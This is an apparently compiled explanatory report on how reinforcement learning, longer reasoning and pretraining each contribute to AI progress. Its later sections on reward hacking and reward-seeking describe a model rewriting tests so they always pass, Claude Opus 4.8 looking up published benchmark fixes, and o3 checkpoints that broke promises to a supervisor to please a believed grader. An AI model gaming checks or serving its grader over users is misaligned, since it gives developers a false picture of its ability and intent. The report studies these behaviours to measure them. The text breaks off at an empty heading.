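The formula worked well within the tested range, predicting runs left out of the fit with a typical error of 1.9 percentage points. When the team fitted it only to the smaller models and predicted the largest model's runs, the error rose to 4.8 points, even though that model was little more than three times the size of the next largest.

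Frontier models are over a thousand times larger than the chess models. If reinforcement learning's best share of compute, which rose from 20% to 28% in the chess results, kept rising by about 7 points for each tenfold increase in model size, it would reach about half at a trillion parameters. That is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 55% for post-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the estimate covers whole companies. A curve that levelled off at 35% could also fit the chess results about as well. The best split for a frontier model also depends on its supply of problems and the cost of grading, and the chess formula includes neither.

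## The limits of reinforcement learning and of longer reasoning

In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write a million tokens and get back a single pass or fail. Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning therefore gives a model far less to learn from than pretraining does for the same compute.

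### How much a pass or fail can teach

Ord measures the feedback in bits, and a pass or fail provides at most one. If a model succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches the full bit only at a success rate of 50%. The length of the rollout does not appear in the formula, so a longer rollout spreads the same information over more tokens. The table applies the formula to rollouts of a million tokens. Its last column uses Ord's estimate that a pretraining token provides about 3 bits.

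| Success rate | Average bits per rollout | Bits per million pretraining tokens | Pretraining tokens with the same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 million | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3 million | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 3 million | 0.03 |

At a 1% success rate, each success provides 6.6 bits of information because it is so surprising, but 99 rollouts in 100 fail, and each failure provides only 0.014 bits. The average information per rollout is the same at a 99% success rate. Feedback is therefore also scarce when a developer trains a model that already succeeds most of the time to succeed almost every time, as many practical uses require.

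The estimate of 3 bits per pretraining token is rough. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a well-trained model can already predict much of that information from the preceding text. The figure of a million tokens per rollout is also a guess. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, counting input and output, on tests where it succeeded half the time at tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord supposes that about a million of those tokens were output. The gap is a hundred times smaller for the 10,000-token rollouts he considers typical of o1's time.

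These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Bits also differ in value. Ord acknowledges that information about whether a model succeeded at a task is nearly always useful, while pretraining also teaches less useful details, such as the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards. A grader can give more than one bit by scoring partial success, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of a detailed score.

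Results from the first reasoning models suggest that a bit of reward can be far more useful than a bit of web text. A million rollouts provide at most a million bits of reward, or 125 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. Yet o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), although their pretraining losses were almost the same. GPT-4.5, with about ten times the pretraining compute of its predecessors, scored 137. Part of o1's lead came from thinking longer before it answered, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, but the lead would be hard to explain if the usefulness of training data depended only on its number of bits.

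Another way to judge the feedback is by how fast it improves the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for the average reward R:

dR/dt = κησ

Here t is training time, κη is a constant for the training recipe, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of rollouts. For pass-or-fail rewards with success rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.1 when p is 1%. The rule therefore predicts a fifth as much progress per update at a 1% success rate as at 50%, although the results carry a twelfth as much information. The report fits the constant on one run and compares the rule's predictions with the results of 318 runs.

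A constant disadvantage for reinforcement learning, even a millionfold one, would multiply the compute needed for every step by the same factor, and each further tenfold increase in compute would bring as much as before. Returns diminish faster if the information per token keeps falling as training goes on, which happens when developers move to longer tasks. If the length of rollouts grows in proportion to the number completed, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many rollouts. This is the more serious version of Ord's argument, because developers want their models to take on longer tasks.

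### The cost of thinking longer

Reinforcement learning improves a reasoning model's answers of a given length and teaches the model to make good use of a much longer chain of thought. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that most of the gains come from the longer thinking. In charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in test-time compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

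The evidence for that ratio is limited. It comes mainly from one company's models and a few benchmarks, and Ord had to infer the compute figures in o1's charts from the spacing because OpenAI left the numbers off the axes. Dividing the credit between reinforcement learning and longer reasoning is also partly arbitrary. Longer reasoning helps so much because reinforcement learning taught the model how to use it, and a base model given the same number of tokens would gain much less.

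If Ord is right, the cost of progress moves from training to use. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for a longer chain of thought with every answer. Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training only while reinforcement learning was a small share of training compute. Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon, which would leave longer chains of thought as the main way to get further gains from this kind of training.

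Ord's own ratio makes further training look more worthwhile than this suggests, at least for a popular model. By that ratio, multiplying reinforcement learning by 100 brings the same gain as making every chain of thought ten times longer. Suppose a developer has spent $100 million on reinforcement learning and expects to spend $5 billion on answering users over the model's lifetime. The extra training would cost $9.9 billion, and the longer chains of thought would add $45 billion. For a gain of this size, training is cheaper as long as the original reinforcement learning budget is less than about an eleventh of the expected spending on answers. The developer would still need enough chips for the training run and enough problems to train on.

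Rising costs per task can also have a less worrying cause. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. Suppose a model spends $5 on a job for which a person would charge $100, and a later model spends $50 on a job for which a person would charge $1,000. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but it is still 5% of the human price. Ord's concern applies if the later model needs $50 for the original $100 job. The two cases look the same on a chart of tokens per task unless it also shows how large the tasks were.

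### Thinking longer than in training

Ord's exchange rate assumes that developers can keep improving a model's results by having it think for longer. That depends on whether the model keeps improving when it thinks for longer than it ever did in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that stop improving at that point from models that continue, which he calls compute extrapolation. If the longest chain of thought in training was 100,000 tokens, a model of the first kind gains nothing from extending it to a million, while a model of the second kind keeps getting better. Tillman thinks o1 and R1 were of the first kind and that developers began to master compute extrapolation only within the last year, perhaps only in some fields.

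His definition ignores a handful of unusually long tasks, since a model learns little from them. It takes N as the compute per task below which 99% of all training compute was used. Extrapolation then has a ceiling, the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, and a slope. To find the slope, one fits a curve f to the results below N and extends it. At a larger amount of compute x, the slope is the number p for which actual performance equals

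f(N) + p × [f(x) − f(N)]

Suppose a model scores 60% at N and the extended curve predicts 80% at ten times N. If the model scores 70% instead, the slope is 0.5, so extra thinking is half as useful as it was within the trained range. Tillman believes that many models will have either no absolute ceiling or a ceiling thousands of times higher than N. Outsiders can't easily check this because companies don't publish how much compute each training task used.

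Compute extrapolation would weaken both of Ord's arguments. A developer could train on 100,000-token rollouts, which give ten results for the compute of one million-token rollout, and still have a model that benefits from using millions of tokens once deployed. Each answer would still be expensive, but that matters less when one answer is enough. A mathematician needs a proof only once, so spending $100,000 to find it is more like a research expense than the running cost of a chatbot.

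The gains would probably be uneven. Tillman expects higher ceilings in mathematics and computer security, where a model can tell whether it is making progress, than in fields where small improvements are hard to recognise. A model that cannot distinguish a better draft of a legal argument from a worse one may use a million tokens without improving the argument. He also warns that tests for dangerous abilities become harder to interpret. An evaluator who spends $100 on each task could miss something the same model can do for $100,000.

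### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning might improve a model by teaching it to solve new problems, or by making it more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to separate these two effects with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, while a large k shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

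The measures can diverge. On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model might solve problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it might solve A on 90% of attempts and never solve B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open base models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion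 parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. During training, accuracy on the first attempt rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

A base model with hundreds of attempts might guess some of the answers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had answered 25 such problems correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The model trained with reinforcement learning had also answered 25, with at least one sound solution for 23. Programming tests, which a guess is very unlikely to pass, gave similar results. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation from a stronger teacher increased the number of problems a model could solve.

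Reinforcement learning is limited because the algorithm learns nothing from a problem when every rollout fails. Training also raises the probability of solutions that have already worked, which makes rarer ones less likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need a new way of reasoning therefore provide no signal.

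Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, but this can fail to protect rare solutions. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains why. The penalty has to be weak for the model to improve much, and a weak penalty may pull the model back only after the probability of the best answers has fallen exponentially. The proof assumes exact calculations, so sampling noise does not cause the problem.

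Longer and more careful training can give different results. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL, which extended reinforcement learning well beyond the usual length, reported that its model kept gaining the ability to solve new problems on some difficult programming tasks and on tasks unlike its training data, but levelled off on other tasks. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), also on prolonged training, the score on programming problems suddenly dropped when the team simply continued one run. The team recovered by resetting the reference model, so that the penalty measured distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original, and by clearing the stored state of the program that updates the parameters.

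The 2026 studies mostly argue that reinforcement learning can do more than Yue and colleagues observed. The curriculum study reports that training on a planned sequence of problems can enable a model to solve problems that the base model could not, even when both get the same large number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a possible explanation, arguing that training improves small skills the model can already practise, and that the model then combines them into solutions it could not reach before.

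The effect could be large. Suppose a problem needs ten steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the problem about six times in a million attempts, and has a 0.15% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the long problem on 35% of attempts. Users would see this as a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

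Part of the dispute is about words, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. In a strict sense, then, reinforcement learning can never produce an answer that the base model could not have produced. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually include a correct solution. The practical question is whether the base model would find one within a realistic number of attempts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this standard to describe the current consensus, which is that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its competence.

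Yue and colleagues' results are strong evidence about the methods and models they tested, but they do not establish a general limit, since later work found exceptions. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and little reinforcement learning by today's standards. Both sides agree that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to start from. The Beam report builds this requirement into its rule for reward, which stops rising at the model's pass@k. A better base model raises that starting point, as the chess experiments also showed.

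### The supply of tasks and checkers

Reinforcement learning needs environments. Each one combines a task, the tools to attempt it and a way to score the result. An environment for a software task includes a working copy of the whole project. Anthropic has thousands of environments, according to 凤凰网.

*SARL* (2026) calls the need for automatic checkers a bottleneck, and tries to avoid it by rewarding the structure of the model's reasoning without checking its answer. Using a language model as the grader is riskier in reinforcement learning than in a one-off filter for synthetic data, because the model in training makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever the grader accepts. The model gradually learns to produce answers that the grader wrongly accepts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that as the reward becomes less independent of the model, measured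 gains depend more on patterns in the grader that the model can exploit.

Real outcomes are harder to game, but reinforcement learning would have to wait for them. If a business plan takes a month to succeed or fail, a run of 1,000 updates that each need new results would take about 83 years. Testing many plans at once would produce more results per month, but each update would still take a month. Developers can shorten the wait with simulations or intermediate scores, but the model may then learn to do well only on those substitutes.

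The shortage would matter less if reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming also improved models at everything else, but Ord suspects that it does this less than pretraining did. Although DeepMind's early game-playing programs were superhuman at the games they practised, its researchers found that training on one Atari game usually hindered learning another. Its Go program could not have played noughts and crosses. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen as targets, so a model that scored better on one test had usually improved at many other things too.

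Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning on one kind of task helps language models with others. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities, more reliably than fine-tuning on examples did. In other work, reasoning learned from checkable tasks helped much less with general questions than with other checkable tasks. Some gains on optimisation puzzles came from superficial shortcuts. The survey attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the base model already suited the new task.

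These findings fit a weaker version of Ord's hypothesis, in which general habits such as checking one's work carry over but knowledge and judgment in a specific field do not. His comparison with game-playing programs is imperfect because those programs started with no broad knowledge, while a language model starts with a great deal. He was also writing in October 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat. That loss has since fallen quickly, so newer models do not get their breadth from reinforcement learning alone.

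### Reward hacking

Even when a task has a clear answer, its checker can accept a bad solution. A model can then earn reward in a way the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a program might change the tests so that they always pass. This earns the same reward as a real repair, so training makes both more likely. Reward can therefore keep rising after the ability it is supposed to measure has stopped improving.

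Benchmark scores have the same weakness. Cursor used an agent to review attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software bugs. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had looked up the published fix instead of working one out. When Cursor hid the project's history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

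Opus's score fell less than the 63% figure might lead one to expect. Looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but sealing the environment lowered it by only 14 points. If the model kept all the fixes it had worked out for itself, it could still solve about three quarters of the problems whose fixes it had previously looked up. Looking up fixes inflated its score, but the model often did so on problems it could have solved itself. Cursor sells a competing model, but that model's score fell further in the test.

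Flaws in training environments have more lasting effects than flaws in a benchmark, because the model learns from them. Even if only 1% of 3,000 environments were flawed, a model could practise cheating in 30 of them. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's account of Kaplan's December post. Kaplan also worries that rules limiting only pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions.

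### Reward-seeking

Beyond particular tricks, a model may learn a general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, whatever its users or developers want. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that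 could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the copies behave differently, those beliefs are affecting their behavior.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
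|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The differences between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves, because both sets of documents discussed honesty and both made the earlier version break promises less often than before. The team also ran 14 programming evaluations in which the documents disagreed about style, such as which quotation marks to use. On average, the model increasingly followed the style the grader supposedly preferred as training went on. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents contrasted the preferences of two other authorities, such as users and leadership. This control makes it less likely that the later versions were simply more influenced by any document they read.

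The model sometimes wrote down its reasons. In one selected example, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. Training that deliberately taught cheating strengthened this tendency to follow the grader. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

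This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but weaker evidence about the models people use, which also go through safety training. Højmark and colleagues doubt that safety training would reliably remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks, and training then does nothing to correct its motive. Some models also recognised that they were being tested, and one sided with the users because it expected a grader to reward that choice.

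The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It and o3 were trained differently, so both results could be right.

One possible explanation is the variety of the training. Suppose a run has 100,000 rollouts, split evenly among its environments. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 10,000 rollouts of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 100, while reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, can help in all 100,000. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare.

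Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and they tested it on several training set-ups. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. If so, adding more kinds of environment, which is the obvious way to broaden a model's skills, would also encourage reward-seeking.

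Developers can already use this kind of theory to suppress some habits. The Beam team predicted which behaviours would spread by looking at how common each was before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favoured it. They then used filters and changes to the reward to reduce unwanted behaviours, such as unnecessary formatting. Reward-seeking will be harder to reduce this way, because measuring how often a model is trying to please its grader takes an experiment like the one on o3, whereas formatting can be measured by counting bullet points.

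## How much each stage has contributed to progress

In the year after GPT-4o came out, OpenAI raised its best score on Anthropic's version of the capability index (AECI) from 127 to 149 with almost no improvement in pretraining loss. Pretraining still deserves some of the credit for this 22-point gain, along with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, because the same reinforcement learning would have achieved much less on a weaker base model.

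### Why there is no single way to divide the credit

Suppose better pretraining alone would raise a model's score by 2 points, reinforcement learning alone would raise it by 1, and both together would raise it by 12. Nine of the 12 points appear only when the developer does both, and the scores give no basis for crediting them to either stage. The table shows four ways of counting each stage's contribution.

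| Way of counting | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add pretraining first | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Add reinforcement learning first | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Average of the two orders | 6.5 | 5.5 | 12 |
| Points lost by removing each one | 11 | 10 | 21 |

Pretraining gets between 17% and 92% of the credit, depending on the method. Economists use the term Shapley value for the average of the credit a stage gets when it is added first and when it is added second. The two stages' Shapley values always add up to the total gain, here 12 points, but they split the nine shared points equally by convention. Adding up the losses from removing each stage gives 21 points because it counts the shared points twice.

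Real training stages do interact. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and in the chess experiments each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helped more when the model had more pretraining. Because developers pretrain first, comparing models before and after reinforcement learning counts all the shared points as gains from reinforcement learning, as in the first row of the table.

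Part of an interaction between two improvements can also come from the choice of scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a model 30 points below the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 4.7%. If two improvements are each worth 15 ECI points, either one alone raises the score to 18.2%, a gain of 13.5 percentage points. Together they raise it to 50%, a gain of 45 percentage points, even though their effects on the ECI are additive.

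### Models with nearly equal loss

The most direct evidence about post-training comes from comparing models with nearly the same pretraining loss. The table lists the losses and AECI scores from Kaplan's December post, as 凤凰网 reports them, alongside scores on Epoch AI's own index. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Release | Loss | AECI | ECI |
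|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. Another index agrees closely with Anthropic's on these models, so the pattern does not depend on how Anthropic ran its tests.

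GPT-4.5 can also be used to estimate roughly how much pretraining compute it would have taken to match the gains of o1 and o3. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, that increase added 10 AECI points. At that rate, matching o1's gain of 15.5 points through pretraining alone would have taken about 35 times GPT-4o's compute, and matching o3's gain about 160 times.

Lorica credits much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. But equal-loss comparisons measure the combined effect of everything after pretraining, including fine-tuning on examples and the longer reasoning that Ord considers the main source of the gains. For example, Epoch AI lists a score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, a feature the two earlier versions lacked. Scores rose by 2.9 AECI points between those two versions and by another 7.6 with Claude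 3.7 Sonnet.

Comparing two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which have the same release date in Epoch AI's data, comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. The ordinary version scored 139.0 on the ECI, and the version that reasons at length scored 144.8. The difference of nearly 6 points still reflects both the extra tokens and the training that taught the model to use them.

Comparing models with equal loss is most reliable when they share a base model, as the Sonnet models probably do. If their base models differ, they could have equal losses on one company's code but differ in other subjects. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 but scored 21 points higher on the ECI 14 months later, a striking gap even though this pair has that problem.

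### How fast open models improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, extended the comparison to 19 open reasoning models. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web pages, code and other text, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for differences in tokens. A simple formula then predicted the ECI score:

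ECI = c + p × loss + q × release date

Here c, p and q are fitted constants, and q is the yearly gain for models with the same loss. The estimate for q was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on a different kind of text, which eases the concern that measuring it only on code is misleading.

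All 19 models were already reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the one-off gain from teaching a model to reason. That may help explain why it is much lower than the roughly 18 points a year implied by GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. Open developers can also fine-tune on the output of stronger models, which raises scores without changing the base model's loss.

The remaining 48% is not a pure measure of pretraining's contribution either. Ivanov's formula adds the effects of loss and time, so it does not account for the possibility that a better base model makes later training more productive. Ivanov calculates that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress if the results applied to closed models, but doubts that they would necessarily apply under such a cap.

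It is unknown whether post-training progress could continue at the same rate on a fixed base model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, but they do not claim to know how strongly future post-training gains depend on better pretraining. If the gains depend on it strongly, progress at a fixed pretraining loss would slow as developers reached the limits of their base models.

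### The acceleration after reasoning models appeared

Epoch AI fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to 10 non-reasoning ones. The reasoning line rises by 14 ECI points a year and the other by 6. The reasoning line also started nearly 5 points higher in September 2024.

If the slower trend had continued, the record would have risen by about 11 points between September 2024 and June 2026. On the fitted lines, it rose by about 29 points. The other 18 points, just over 60% of the rise, came from the initial jump and the steeper slope. This split doesn't isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also includes any later improvements in pretraining. The slower line includes post-training done before reasoning models existed.

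Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more carefully whether there was a break in the trend. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of these measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

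The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these, but there was also only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show an acceleration. The three measures on which progress did speed up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. This supports the view that reinforcement learning caused much of the acceleration, though progress in other fields may have sped up less.

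The dates fit less well. A separate analysis by Epoch AI puts the break in the ECI in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, while the break in METR's time horizon came in October. Some of the gap may arise because a bend in a short series is hard to date. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, offers another explanation for the apparent acceleration, which is that people design benchmarks around the models they have. The two measures could therefore share the same distortion, in which case they would not confirm each other. This distortion could affect the slopes, but it explains the jump less convincingly, because o1 scored far above GPT-4o on much the same kind of index with no change in loss.

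### Better data and better model designs

Within pretraining, developers have improved both the training text and the model design. Patel and Han compared these improvements by training old and new designs on old and new data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and a published model recipe, which covered details such as the architecture and learning-rate schedule. The earliest were OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the GPT-2 recipe. The latest were Ultra-FineWeb, a much larger dataset selected by a program trained to predict which pages improve a model, and the OLMo-2 recipe.

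Patel and Han compared models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would not have been a fair comparison between models trained on different text. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, which means the newer data would let a model reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute. Six years of better model design improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

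Credit is easier to divide between data and design than between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A formula that simply added the effects of data and design explained 88% of the variation in scores, so most improvements in one did not depend on the other.

The experiment's main weakness is its small scale. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses ten million times as much compute as its largest run. At that size, careful filtering may matter less, and model design probably matters more. Patel and Han argue that much research on design has made large runs possible by preventing numerical failures and reducing memory use. Small runs can't measure the benefit of preventing a failure that only happens in large ones. The experiment also left out synthetic data and post-training.

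### Compute efficiency and the size of the run

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that compute efficiency improved about sixfold a year, meaning that each year a developer needed a sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability. Over six years, that rate would give a gain of nearly 47,000-fold. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to a gain of only 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

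Part of this difference comes from what each estimate covers. The higher estimate uses the scores of finished models, so a gain from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning can look like better use of training compute. o1's lead over GPT-4o would count as an efficiency gain, even though the loss had hardly changed. The efficiency estimate therefore overlaps with the equal-loss comparisons, and the contributions they measure can't be added together.

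Another part comes from the size of the training runs. Many improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they help little or not at all in small runs but a great deal in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. In this example, the design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25 FLOP.

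A small difference between the exponents of two scaling laws is enough to produce this effect. Suppose reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. The old method then needs compute that grows as C^(b/a) to match the new one, so the efficiency gain grows as C^(b/a − 1). If b is about 11% larger than a, the gain rises from 1.1 to 4 over five tenfold increases in compute.

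Algorithms and compute also share credit when a new method saves little compute in small training runs but improves the results of large ones. An estimate that covers several years can therefore credit algorithms with gains that also required far more compute.

Measuring progress more often reduces this problem. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the company tested the new methods at 10^25 FLOP, it might find that the old ones needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match them, a gain of 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months. If so, the growth in compute between measurements would inflate their figures only slightly.

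The share of progress credited to compute depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, the combined effect equals a 30-fold increase in compute each year. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplications become additions, larger runs account for 47% of that growth. If efficiency grows only 1.9-fold a year, as the small-scale estimate suggests, they account for just over 70%. Kaplan's view that algorithms have dominated recent progress fits the higher efficiency estimate better, as does Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

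None of these methods isolates the contribution of synthetic data. Any benefit from synthetic text in pretraining may appear as lower loss or better efficiency, while the benefit from machine-written solutions in fine-tuning appears as a gain at equal loss.

### From 2020 to 2023

Pretraining almost certainly contributed the most to progress in this period. At the usual rate of fivefold a year, training compute for frontier models grew about 125-fold over three years. Reinforcement learning had a much smaller role, and OpenAI's InstructGPT appeared only in 2022.

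Epoch AI's capability scores (ECI) begin in December 2021, so they cover only the second half of the period. They rise from 118.6 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 125.8 for GPT-4 a year later, and the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.08 between the two. Meta's Llama 2 models, from July 2023, show the effect of pretraining scale alone more clearly. Meta trained all of them on 2 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter model used ten times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter one, and it scored 15 points higher on the ECI.

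Pretraining also improved in ways other than adding compute. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher and scored 111 to Gopher's 104, although the margins of error overlap widely. The evidence that pretraining contributed most to progress is strong, but how much of that contribution came from compute, data or model design remains uncertain. The index may understate the contribution of early post-training, which made models much easier to use even when it did not improve their exam scores.

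### From 2023 to 2025

After GPT-4, post-training and longer reasoning contributed the most to progress, at least at OpenAI. GPT-5.2's ECI score was 27 points higher than GPT-4's, yet Mowshowitz found little difference between their pretraining losses. Most of the gain came after reasoning models arrived, as the score rose by less than 3 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

The three Claude Sonnet models support the same conclusion for Anthropic between June 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI's change of tokenizer may hide some improvement in its pretraining, but it can't explain the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3.

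It is less clear that post-training contributed more than pretraining at every developer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro set ECI records in 2025, but there are no comparable figures for how much their base models had improved. Ivanov's estimate for open models, which covers 2025 and the first half of 2026, suggests that pretraining and post-training contribute roughly equally once a developer has a reasoning model.

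### In 2026

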